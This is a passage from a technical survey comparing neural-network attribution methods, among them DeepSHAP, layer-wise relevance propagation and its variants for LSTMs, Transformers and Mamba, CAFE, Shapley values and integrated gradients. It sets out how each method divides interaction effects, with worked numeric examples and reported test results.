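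Contextual decomposition's averaged split also fits this description if the two sets are the group and its complement. Putting each input in its own set would give the unit's exact Shapley values, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with k.

Using more sets should bring the scores closer to those exact values, and it did in a small test by Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They took a ReLU of four inputs plus 100 and drew the inputs 100 times from between −1,000 and 1,000. A modified RevealCancel rule came much closer to the exact values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel. In a deep network, however, exact values at each unit don't give exact values for the whole model, because the rules pass credit back linearly from one unit to the next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two networks that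 compute the same function may get different scores. They recommend such methods for debugging and exploration, and exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions.

### DeepSHAP: many baselines

DeepSHAP, which the same researchers developed, runs DeepLIFT with many baseline inputs and averages the scores. An earlier version used the average input as a single baseline, which gives a different answer when the model isn't linear. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 2, and the two baselines are −4 and 4. The unit's output is 2 higher than it would be at the average baseline, 0. But it is 2 higher than at −4 and 2 lower than at 4, so the average of the separate differences is 0. Chen and colleagues prove that comparing with each baseline separately and then averaging is correct for Shapley values defined over a set of baselines.

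Using many baselines also helps with features that equal a single baseline. Such a feature has Δ = 0 and gets no credit, so a black baseline gives almost no credit to the black parts of an image. When the researchers used a black baseline to explain pictures of a dark plane, horse and ostrich, the dark pixels got little credit. The same pixels got much more when the baselines were 1,000 random training images.

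The choice of baselines also changes what the attributions measure. Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When the baselines came from the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When they were other older men, sex contributed nothing, age contributed less, and physical activity contributed much more.

DeepSHAP also extends Rescale to chains of different models. For example, a bank's model might use a credit score computed by another company's model. The bank can calculate how much the credit score contributed to its model's output and send that number to the company, which divides it among its own inputs in proportion to their contributions to the score. Neither has to reveal its model. In a simulated version of this case, the resulting attributions did about as well in removal tests as the best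 methods that need access to every model, and took far less computing time.

None of this changes how a unit divides its interaction term. With any single baseline, Rescale still gives zeros in a case like example B. Averaging over baselines helps only if other baselines lead to a different comparison.

### Do the later layers matter?

DeepLIFT did well in a test that many similar methods failed. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) studied methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for passing scores backwards. They replaced the learned weights of the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with random ones, starting from the last layer. The last layers determine which class the network predicts, so randomizing them should change the explanation. DeepLIFT's heat maps did change, but those of guided backpropagation, several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation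 and other methods stayed almost the same.

Methods that pass back only positive scores fail because each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices turns almost any starting vector towards the same direction. The later layers can still change the overall strength of the heat map but barely change its pattern. DeepLIFT avoids this because negative weights turn positive contributions into negative ones and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed as well.

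The paper's title suggests a broader criticism than its results support. The results apply only to modified backpropagation rules, and not to all of those. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation passed the test, since it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. The paper exempts integrated gradients and methods that only change the input, and it did not examine contextual decomposition. For an allocation rule, passing shows only that the scores depend on the later layers. A split of 3 and −2 would pass as easily as one of 2 and −1.

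### Separate scores for opposing influences

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines conflicts like the one in example B by what happens when features are removed. One set of features counteracts another if it reverses at least part of the other's effect, and the size of the conflict is the amount reversed, which is 3 in example B. By these definitions, Rescale hides the conflict, because it gives the group a score of zero, and RevealCancel underreports it, because it shows only 1.5, half of the conflict.

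Their example is a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain adds 0.9, and pain that gets worse with breathing subtracts 1, so the unit outputs zero. Rescale would give both symptoms zero, and RevealCancel would give them 0.45 and −0.45. In the multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) they examined, on average 49% of the units took part in conflicts of this kind that gradient-based methods miss.

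Their own method, which Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023), in *CAFE*, introduced, keeps two running totals for each feature, one for its positive influence and one for its negative influence. The totals stay separate all the way to the output, so a feature that pushes in both directions gets two scores. The biases get scores of their own, measured against a copy of the network without biases. A setting c between 0 and 1 controls how much of a cancelled influence counts. The rules give the following scores in the three examples:

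| Example | Group | Complement | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 3c | −3c | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | −3 |

In B, CAFE lets the user set λ through c, since λ = 1 − c. The scores match Rescale's at c = 0 and RevealCancel's at c = ½, and at c = 1 they are the two full influences of 3 and −3. In C, the bias appears as a third contributor that counteracts the other two.

Two separate scores are most useful when a feature's opposing influences pass through different units. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. One hidden ReLU unit takes the first input minus the second, and another takes the second minus the first. When both inputs are 1, RevealCancel gives each input ½ at one unit and −½ at the other, which cancel at the output. CAFE with c = 1 gives each input scores of 1 and −1, and gives 1 to the bias that produces the output.

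Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE on artificial data in which some features switched off the effects of others. In ReLU networks, with c = 1, its typical error against the expected scores was 0.35 to 0.52, compared with 1.12 to 1.59 for sampled Shapley values and 2.04 to 3.19 for Rescale. They left out RevealCancel because its only available software required an outdated version of TensorFlow. Shapley values give half of a cancelled influence to each side, so their large errors suggest that the expected scores counted such influences in full. If so, the test favoured CAFE, which also counts them in full when c = 1.

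Tests on five real datasets don't favour that setting. They measured how well the scores predicted changes in a network's output when the researchers altered its inputs. On home-equity loan applications, with small changes to the inputs, the error was 13.60 for Rescale, 12.23 for sampled Shapley values, 11.90 for CAFE with c = 1 and 11.64 with c = ½. Moderate settings also did best on hospital records, though the differences were smaller. On data about income and German credit, the choice of c made almost no difference.

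## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which predates DeepLIFT, divides the output itself rather than a change from a baseline, so it needs only one input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the output as the total relevance and passes each unit's share back to that unit's inputs, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer, a form of completeness known as conservation.

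Bach and colleagues define LRP by this requirement and point out that many formulas satisfy it. One of their examples divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In example A, this would give the group 0.6 and the complement 0.4, so the complement would seem to support the output even though it lowered that output from 3 to 1. Bach and colleagues consider such scores unrealistic for many classification problems.

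### The basic rule

Let z = β + γ + b be a unit's summed input and R the relevance that arrives at the unit. The basic rule shares R in proportion to the parts of the sum:

- group: R × β / z
- complement: R × γ / z
- bias: R × b / z

The activation function σ does not appear in LRP's propagation rule. It affects how much relevance reaches a unit, because the layer above shares its relevance in proportion to the activations it receives, but not the ratio in which the unit passes that relevance on. LRP therefore divides the interaction term implicitly, through these proportions, without computing it.

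In example A, R and z are both 1, so the group gets 3 and the complement gets −2 (λ = 0). In example B, the unit outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance from it. Both scores are therefore zero (λ = 1). DeepLIFT's closely related Rescale rule gives the same scores as LRP in both examples.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) introduces the idea with the example of Alice, who earns income from two positions. Her total income is a sum, so it is obvious how much comes from each position. A nonlinear unit is more like a progressive income tax. One can divide Alice's tax bill in proportion to her two incomes, but if she had only one of them, she would owe less tax on it than its share of the bill.

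*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) notes that the basic rule matches gradient times input in ReLU networks. The two methods differ with other activation functions. Suppose a tanh unit without a bias receives 3 from the group and −1 from the complement. Its output is tanh(2) = 0.96, which the basic rule splits into 1.45 and −0.48. Gradient times input gives only 0.21 and −0.07, which sum to 0.14, because the curve is nearly flat at 2. The basic rule's scores sum to the output, but the group's score exceeds any output a tanh unit can produce.

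### Relevance absorbed by biases

A bias has no inputs, so any relevance it receives stays there. In example C, the basic rule gives 1 to the group, 3 to the complement and −3 to the bias. These sum to the output of 1, but the group and the complement alone sum to 4.

In general, the inputs receive R × (1 − b/z) in total. A bias with the same sign as z absorbs relevance, and one with the opposite sign, as in example C, adds to the inputs' total. Relevance is conserved if the bias is counted as an extra input, but the scores of the actual features alone do not sum to the output.

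Bach and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to redistribute the bias's share among the inputs. In example C, an equal split gives the group −0.5 and the rest of the input 1.5, so the group appears to count against an output that it helped to produce. In their 2017 work on sentiment models, Arras and colleagues included a setting that determines whether biases absorb relevance.

Another remedy is to leave the bias out of the denominator, which gives 0.25 and 0.75, the same as Rescale. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) warns that this can reverse signs. For example, if the inputs contribute 1 and −2 and the bias is 3, the unit outputs 2. Without the bias, the denominator is −1, so the input that raised the output gets −2 and the one that lowered it gets 4.

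### Three variants

The basic rule divides by z, so scores become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator. The α–β rule shares relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), describes the γ-rule, which favours positive contributions by an adjustable amount.

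These Greek letters have nothing to do with the group part β and the complement part γ, so the coefficients below are p and q for the α–β rule and k for the γ-rule. P is the sum of a unit's positive contributions and N the sum of its negative ones, both including the bias. For a unit with a positive sum, an input that contributes x gets R times the following:

- **ε-rule:** x / (z + ε)
- **γ-rule:** (1 + k)x / (z + kP) if x is positive, and x / (z + kP) if it is negative
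- **α–β rule:** px / P if x is positive, and qx / N if it is negative, where p + q = 1

The setting p = 2, q = −1 is often written as "α = 2, β = 1", with the minus sign moved into the formula. The table treats the group and the complement as one input each.

| Rule | A | B | C | Bias in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3, −2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | −3 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 | −1.5 |
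| γ-rule, k = 0.25 | 2.14, −1.14 | 0, 0 | 0.63, 1.88 | −1.5 |
| α–β rule, p = 1, q = 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0 |
| α–β rule, p = 2, q = −1 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 | −1 |

In example A, the γ-rule covers the whole range from λ = 0 to λ = 1. At k = 0 it is the same as the basic rule. At k = ⅓ the scores are 2 and −1, which is the equal split. As k grows further, they approach 1 and 0, the scores that the α–β rule gives for p = 1.

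The setting p = 2, q = −1 also gives 2 and −1 in A, but only by coincidence, because it always assigns twice the unit's relevance to the positive inputs and minus that relevance to the negative ones. With contributions of 3 and −1, the unit outputs 2 and the scores are 4 and −2. The group gets more than the 3 it would produce alone, and λ is −1. The averaged split gives 2.5 and −0.5.

The ε-rule is not complete, because the stabiliser absorbs relevance too. With ε = 1, it absorbs half of the output in A. This value of ε is large for a constant that only has to prevent division by zero, but *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses it in the fully connected layer of its tissue classifiers, with the α–β rule in the convolutional layers. The amount of relevance the stabiliser absorbs in the fully connected layer depends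 on the size of the units' sums.

### Gates in LSTMs

None of these rules covers a product of two computed values, as at an LSTM's gates. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, the study that tested contextual decomposition on addition and subtraction, compares four rules for such products. They differ in how they share a product's relevance between the gate and the signal, which is the value that the gate multiplies:

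- The signal takes everything.
- Each takes half.
- Each takes a share in proportion to its value.
- Each takes a share in proportion to its absolute value.

In the earlier forget-gate example, the gate is at 0.6 (0.4 from the phrase and 0.2 from the complement) and the signal is 2 (3 and −1). The rules divide the product of 1.2 as follows:

| Rule | Gate | Signal | Phrase | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
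| Signal takes all | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Half each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Proportional | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1.57 | −0.37 |

Halving gives the same scores as splitting the cross terms equally between the phrase and the complement. The proportional rule is harder to defend, since a product is not the sum of its factors. It also becomes unstable when the factors have opposite signs. If the gate is 0.6 and the signal is −0.5, the product is −0.3, which the rule splits into −1.8 for the gate and 1.5 for the signal. Calculating the proportions from absolute values avoids this problem.

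*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) gives two arguments for assigning all the relevance to the signal. The first is that the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. The second uses deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates a unit's relevance by a linear expansion around a nearby point where the relevance is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the product of gate and signal is zero only when the signal is. The nearest such point has the same gate input and a signal of zero. Only the signal differs between that point and the actual input, so the signal receives all the relevance.

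In the addition test, LRP did as well as contextual decomposition, gradient times input and occlusion when its product rule gave all relevance to the signal, but it did worse with the three other product rules. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* likewise cites earlier evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when gates receive relevance.

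However, the addition test suits the signal-takes-all rule. The task usually includes separate markers that tell the network which two numbers to add. The researchers removed them because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get. A marker would presumably act through the gates, so the test leaves out the case where the rules disagree most.

### Attention and normalisation

In Transformers, LRP needs rules for attention and normalisation layers such as LayerNorm. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies these two as the main reasons simple gradient-based scores are unreliable. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normaliser (LayerNorm's scaling factor) as constants, as Yang and colleagues' method does. Both steps are then linear, so the basic rule applies.

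The normaliser is fixed because doubling the input to LayerNorm leaves its output almost unchanged, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives contributions that almost cancel. Achtibat and colleagues report that, with typical values, a constant term would absorb more than 99% of the relevance.

Fixing the attention weights has a more serious drawback, because all relevance then passes through the values and none through the queries and keys. A word that only directs attention to another word therefore receives no relevance.

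When an attention weight multiplies a value, AttnLRP gives each half of the relevance. With a baseline of zero, the whole product is interaction, and the Shapley value also splits it equally. For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation at the actual input. A softmax of zeros is not zero, so Achtibat and colleagues let a constant term absorb relevance, as a bias would.

In the earlier attention example, the complement's attention scores put a weight of 0.88 on the group's value of 4. If the value at the second position is zero, the head outputs 3.52. CP-LRP assigns all of it to the group. AttnLRP assigns half, 1.76, to the group and half to the attention weights. Of the weights' half, 0.42 reaches the complement's scores and the softmax's constant term absorbs 1.34, so the group and the complement together receive 2.18 of the 3.52.

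Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can be worse. If an attention score of zero receives relevance, the next step has no contributions to distribute it among and divides by almost zero. In one example, a question about a text on Mount Everest, two rules that enforced conservation at the softmax produced scores as large as 10¹⁵, while the scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

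Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods by removing parts of the input, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, so higher is better.

| Method | Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2-7b, film reviews | Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
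| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On images, nearly all of AttnLRP's lead over the original CP-LRP comes from using the γ-rule instead of the ε-rule in linear layers. Changing the treatment of attention as well adds only 0.13. On text, both methods use the ε-rule, so the gains come from AttnLRP's new rules. The largest difference was on Mixtral 8x7b, a model that uses a softmax to route each word to specialised sub-networks. When it answered questions about a text, the highest-scoring word was in the correct answer in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP.

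The AttnLRP paper also uses the method to find individual neurons. The language model Phi-1.5 completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responded to text about cold. After the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. The amplified neuron may account for much of that change, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the relevance ranking than switching off only the first neuron would have been.

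Other parts of a Transformer can also break conservation. *Revisiting LRP* criticizes existing versions for ignoring the positional encoding, which represents word order. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early LRP code for Transformers applied its special rules only in the attention blocks, not the feed-forward ones.

### Halving or fixing a factor in Mamba

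Mamba is a type of network that processes a sequence step by step, like an LSTM. It computes some of its parameters anew from each input, and these selection parameters determine what it keeps in memory. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found three places where gradient times input violates conservation, and changed the calculation at each:

- **Activation function:** Mamba uses SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid as a constant.
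- **Memory:** it treats the selection parameters as constants, so relevance flows only through the stored values.
- **Gate:** the memory's output is multiplied by a gate, and each factor gets half of the relevance.

Without the last change, gradient times input assigns the whole product's relevance to each factor, which doubles the total. Leave-one-out makes the same error. Treating the gate as a constant would also restore conservation, by assigning all the relevance to the memory's output.

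The following table compares these choices with the same kind of removal test, on film reviews (SST-2) and ImageNet photographs.

| Treatment | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary gradient at the activation function | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Ordinary gradient at the gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate fixed as a constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Ordinary gradient for the selection parameters | 0.577 | 0.144 |

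Halving did best at the gate. Holding the gate constant did worse on both datasets, even though it conserves relevance and the ordinary gradient doubles it. At the memory, holding the parameters constant was by far the most important change. The best treatment therefore differs between two products in the same network. Conservation was the reason for changing the rule, but it does not explain this difference or predict which rule ranks features best.

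### Approximating interventions

LRP can also score a network's internal components. Activation patching tests a component directly by replacing its activation with the one from a different prompt and rerunning the model from there. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the change in activation by a gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces that gradient with a coefficient from LRP. It treats attention weights and normalisers as constants, and splits relevance equally between the two factors multiplied at a gate.

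For a ReLU without a bias, the LRP coefficient (output divided by input) equals the gradient. For GELU, which is common in Transformers, the two can have opposite signs. At an input of −1, GELU outputs −0.16, so the LRP coefficient is 0.16, while the gradient is −0.08.

The researchers compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in eight language models. The task was to identify who receives something, as in the sentence about Mary and John. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for the outputs of attention layers, but the researchers suggest that choosing the rules more carefully might improve them.

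This is stronger evidence than a removal test that only compares rankings, since RelP predicts the sizes of measured effects. But activation patching, like leave-one-out, attributes the whole interaction term to the component it changes. A high correlation therefore shows that RelP approximates such effects well, but not that LRP divides interactions among components correctly.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a study of forecasting models, uses LRP rules for Transformers and then averages the absolute values of each input's relevance. The final scores do not satisfy conservation because they no longer sum to the output.

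### Choosing rules by layer

Researchers usually defend having so many rules on practical grounds. In deep networks, gradients can change erratically from one input to the next, which makes the resulting maps noisy. Using a γ-rule or α–β rule in the right layers makes the maps more stable and easier to read. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that mixing rules across layers works well in image networks, while the ε-rule with a small ε works well in convolutional networks for text. Achtibat and colleagues found that vision Transformers need the γ-rule and language models do not. The large gain on ImageNet supports the finding for vision Transformers.

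Readable maps can still be misleading. Rules that pass back only positive scores failed Sixt and colleagues' randomisation test, and in example A such a rule also hides that the complement lowered the output.

The choice of rules is a further problem. Achtibat and colleagues write that the γ-rule's coefficient must be tuned to the model and the dataset. For the image version of MambaLRP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried all eight ways of assigning the basic rule or the γ-rule to three kinds of layer. The removal-test scores ranged from 4.196 to 4.715, and the paper's main comparison reports the best one. The choice matters little to the ranking of methods here, because using the basic rule throughout scored 4.684, while the best competing method scored 2.676. But when the test is also used to select the rule, a high score is not independent evidence that the rule describes the network correctly.

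The more basic objection is that LRP doesn't fully define the quantity it explains. A leave-one-out score is the change in the output when a feature is removed, however one computes it. An LRP score that results from different rules in different layers is fully defined only by the list of those rules. Conservation is a form of completeness and doesn't narrow the definition much.

Deep Taylor decomposition is meant to provide a common justification, but its results depend on the expansion point. Arras and colleagues use it to assign all of a product's relevance to the signal, while Achtibat and colleagues use it to assign half to each factor. Within AttnLRP, the softmax rule comes from an expansion at the actual input, and the normalisation rule comes from an expansion at zero. Achtibat and colleagues justify expanding at zero by noting that an expansion at the actual input would leave almost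 no relevance for the features. This is a sensible reason to prefer a rule, but it is based on the scores the rule produces rather than on a prior definition of what a feature contributed.

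## Shapley values and integrated gradients on the whole model

Shapley values and integrated gradients, which both come from cooperative game theory, treat the network as a single function and divide only the interactions in its final output. DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and contextual decomposition instead divide credit at each unit and pass the result on to the next.

### Dividing what a team earns

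In a cooperative game, a function v gives the worth of every possible set of players, such as the profit a company would make if only those employees came to work. The worth of the empty set is zero. The problem is how to divide the worth of the full set among the players.

Paying each player what the team would lose without them fails in the same way as removal scores. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of a team that earns 1 only if everyone is present. The team would lose the full 1 without any one member, so each member could claim all of it.

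Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, is to imagine the players arriving one at a time in random order. A player's share is the average amount by which that player's arrival changes the team's worth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as the player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. For player i among n players, it is

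φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in S arrive before i.

The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists the three axioms from which Shapley derived this formula:

- **Efficiency:** if the players outside a set T never affect the worth of any coalition, the shares of the players in T sum to v(T).
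- **Symmetry:** renaming the players doesn't change what each role receives.
- **Linearity:** a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each.

This form of efficiency also implies that a player who never changes the value of any coalition gets zero. Later papers usually list this property separately as the dummy axiom.

The axioms allow only one division. Any game is a sum of surpluses, one for each set of players. A set's surplus is the value it produces beyond what its smaller subsets produce. Linearity allows each surplus to be divided separately, efficiency requires that all of it go to the set's members, and symmetry requires that they get equal shares.

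With two players, the group and its complement, the surpluses are the two solo effects and the interaction term I. Each side gets its solo effect plus ½I, so λ = ½. In a pure interaction among n players, each player gets 1/n of the interaction term, because a player adds something only when it arrives last, which happens in 1/n of the orders. In the toy scene classifier, where a book adds 3 points and a book, desk and lamp together add another 2, the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each, for a total of 5.

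### Why symmetry matters

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values the basis of SHAP, a popular family of attribution methods. The players are the input features, and the worth of a set of features is the model's output when only those features are present, minus its output when none are.

Lundberg and Lee state that only Shapley values have all three of the properties they call local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness means that features absent from the input get a score of zero. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. An earlier theorem of this kind also required symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee considered redundant.

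The three properties alone do not determine λ. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows this with a method that always adds the features in the same fixed order. The method has all three properties, but for the product of three features it gives the whole output to whichever feature comes last. With two players, always adding the group first gives λ = 0, and always adding it second gives λ = 1. A weighted average of the two orders can give any λ in between and still has the three properties. Of all these requirements, only symmetry singles out λ = ½.

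### Equal splits at each unit

Contextual decomposition's averaged split is the two-player Shapley value at a single activation function. Chaining such splits doesn't generally give the Shapley value of the whole model. For example, suppose a second unit takes the output h of example A and computes ReLU(h − 0.5). With β = 3 and γ = −2, h is 1 and the final output is 0.5. The baseline output is 0.

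The averaged split divides h into 2 for the group and −1 for the complement. At the second unit, with the bias first, the changes in output are:

- group first: ReLU(2 − 0.5) − ReLU(−0.5) = 1.5
- group second: ReLU(2 − 1 − 0.5) − ReLU(−1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- complement first: ReLU(−1 − 0.5) − ReLU(−0.5) = 0
- complement second: ReLU(2 − 1 − 0.5) − ReLU(2 − 0.5) = −1

The averages are 1 for the group and −0.5 for the complement.

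For the whole-model Shapley value, one runs both units together with each set of parts present:

| Parts present | h | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Group only | 3 | 2.5 |
| Complement only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 |

The group changes the final output by 2.5 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 1.5. The complement changes it by 0 if it comes first and by 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 if it comes second, so its score is −1.

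Both pairs of scores sum to 0.5, so a completeness check would not reveal the difference. The whole model's interaction term is 0.5 − 2.5 − 0 = −2. The chained split assigns three-quarters of it to the group, even though λ is ½ at each unit.

The discrepancy arises because the chained split evaluates the second unit at h = 2 and h = −1, which the network never produces with these parts. The real h is 0, 1 or 3, and a ReLU cannot output a negative number.

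A single unit with a bias of −0.5 computes the same function as these two units, since ReLU(ReLU(z) − 0.5) equals ReLU(z − 0.5) for every z. On that smaller network, the averaged split gives 1.5 and −1, the exact Shapley values. The chained scores therefore depend on how the network is built, even when the function is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues regard independence from such details, which they call implementation invariance, as a basic requirement.

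Sundararajan and Najmi make the same criticism of DeepSHAP, which also works layer by layer. Suppose a network multiplies three features by first computing x₁·x₂ and then multiplying the result by x₃. If all features are 1 and the baseline is 0, the layered calculation gives ½ to x₃ and ¼ each to x₁ and x₂. If the network computes x₂·x₃ first, x₁ gets the ½ instead. The whole-model Shapley value gives each feature ⅓ in both cases.

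The general problem is that Shapley values have no chain rule (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*). The local split is still exact if only linear steps follow it, because of the linearity axiom. Errors appear when the output of one nonlinear step feeds another, as happens throughout a deep network.

### Drawing the players

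The whole-model Shapley value of a group is ambiguous because it depends on whether the group's features count as separate players or as one. In the product x₁·x₂·x₃, with all features at 1 and a baseline of zero, three separate players get ⅓ each, so the group {x₁, x₂} gets ⅔ in total. If x₁ and x₂ instead form a single player, which is either wholly present or wholly absent, there are only two players and the group gets ½.

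The difference grows with the size of the input. Imagine a 20-word sentence whose score is 1 only if every word is present. A two-word phrase can get three different shares:

- **Sum of its words' scores, among 20 players:** 2/20, or 0.10
- **One player among 18 single words:** 1/19, or about 0.05
- **One player against the rest of the sentence:** ½

All three are correct Shapley values or sums of them, but for different games. Symmetry requires that players be treated equally but doesn't specify who the players are. Contextual decomposition treats the phrase and the rest of the sentence as two players, while Chen and colleagues sum the attributions within each group when they apply DeepSHAP to groups of genes. Two methods' phrase scores may therefore differ because the methods define the players differently, rather than because they divide interactions differently.

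### Integrated gradients

Dividing each feature's change from its baseline value to its actual value into many small steps can make the number of players matter less. Sundararajan and Najmi treat each step as a separate player, compute the Shapley values of all the steps, and add up those that belong to the same feature. As the steps become smaller, the result for a smooth function approaches integrated gradients.

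For the function x₁·x₂², with both features at 1 and a baseline of zero, using one step per feature gives the ordinary Shapley value, which is ½ for each feature. The share for x₁ falls to 5/12, or about 0.42, with two steps per feature and to 0.35 with ten, and it approaches ⅓ as the number of steps grows.

Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients directly. They move all features from the baseline x′ to the actual input x at the same relative speed, so that α, the fraction of the way completed, runs from 0 to 1. Each feature's score is its total change times the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the way:

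IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

For x₁·x₂², both features equal α along this path. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂² = α², which averages ⅓. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which averages ⅔. The whole output here is interaction. Baniecki and colleagues list the same shares for this term, and Shapley shares of ½ and ½.

Integrated gradients are complete for any sufficiently smooth function, because integrating the gradient along a path gives the total change in the output. They also satisfy implementation invariance, because they depend only on the function's gradients.

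In a single ReLU unit, each input's average slope is its weight times a factor shared by all inputs, so the integrated gradients scores are proportional to β and γ. They match the scores from DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which are 3 and −2 in example A, zero for both sides in B, and 0.25 and 0.75 in C. But the two methods can differ in deeper networks. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function in different ways. With inputs of 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Rescale gives the same scores for one network but 2 and −1 for the other.

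Merging a group into a single quantity that moves from baseline to input also leaves the sum of the group's integrated gradients unchanged. In x₁·x₂·x₃, each feature gets ⅓. If one quantity y sets both x₁ and x₂, the function becomes y²·x₃ and y gets ⅔, which equals the sum of the shares of x₁ and x₂. This is an advantage for scoring phrases and image patches.

### Sharing by player or by exponent

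Shapley values divide x₁·x₂² equally between the two features because removing either one makes the output zero. Integrated gradients give x₂ more credit because it enters the product twice, which is the same reasoning behind the earlier example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on (x₁ + x₂)³, with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero. The output is 216. Alone, x₁ produces 125 and x₂ produces 1, so the interaction term is 90. Shapley values split this term equally, giving totals of 170 for x₁ and 46 for x₂. Integrated gradients give 180 and 36, which keeps the inputs' ratio of 5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi find the second division a bit more principled, and it seems natural here because the function depends only on the sum of the inputs, so a unit of either has the same effect.

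The minimum of two inputs is a harder case for integrated gradients. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, they give all the credit to the smaller input, which limits the result throughout the path. Shapley values give each ½, because neither input alone raises the minimum above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. (For inputs of 5 and 1, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives ½ each.)

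The argument from exponents also depends on how one describes the input. Suppose a model computes the volume of a box with a square base as height × width², and both measurements are 1. Integrated gradients give ⅓ to the height and ⅔ to the width. If the model receives the area of the base instead of its width, the formula becomes height × area and each feature gets ½, although the box and its volume are the same. Shapley values are ½ and ½ in both versions. But if the model receives the width and the depth as separate features, the Shapley value of each of the three features is ⅓, so the base gets ⅔ in total.

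Integrated gradients depend on the scale used to measure a feature, while Shapley values depend on how many features describe the same thing. The dependence on the number of features seems more serious for pixels and the components of word vectors, where the division into features is fairly arbitrary. Shapley values are the better choice for yes-or-no features, because the intermediate values on an integrated gradients path have no meaning. Integrated gradients also require a differentiable model, which rules out models built from decision trees.

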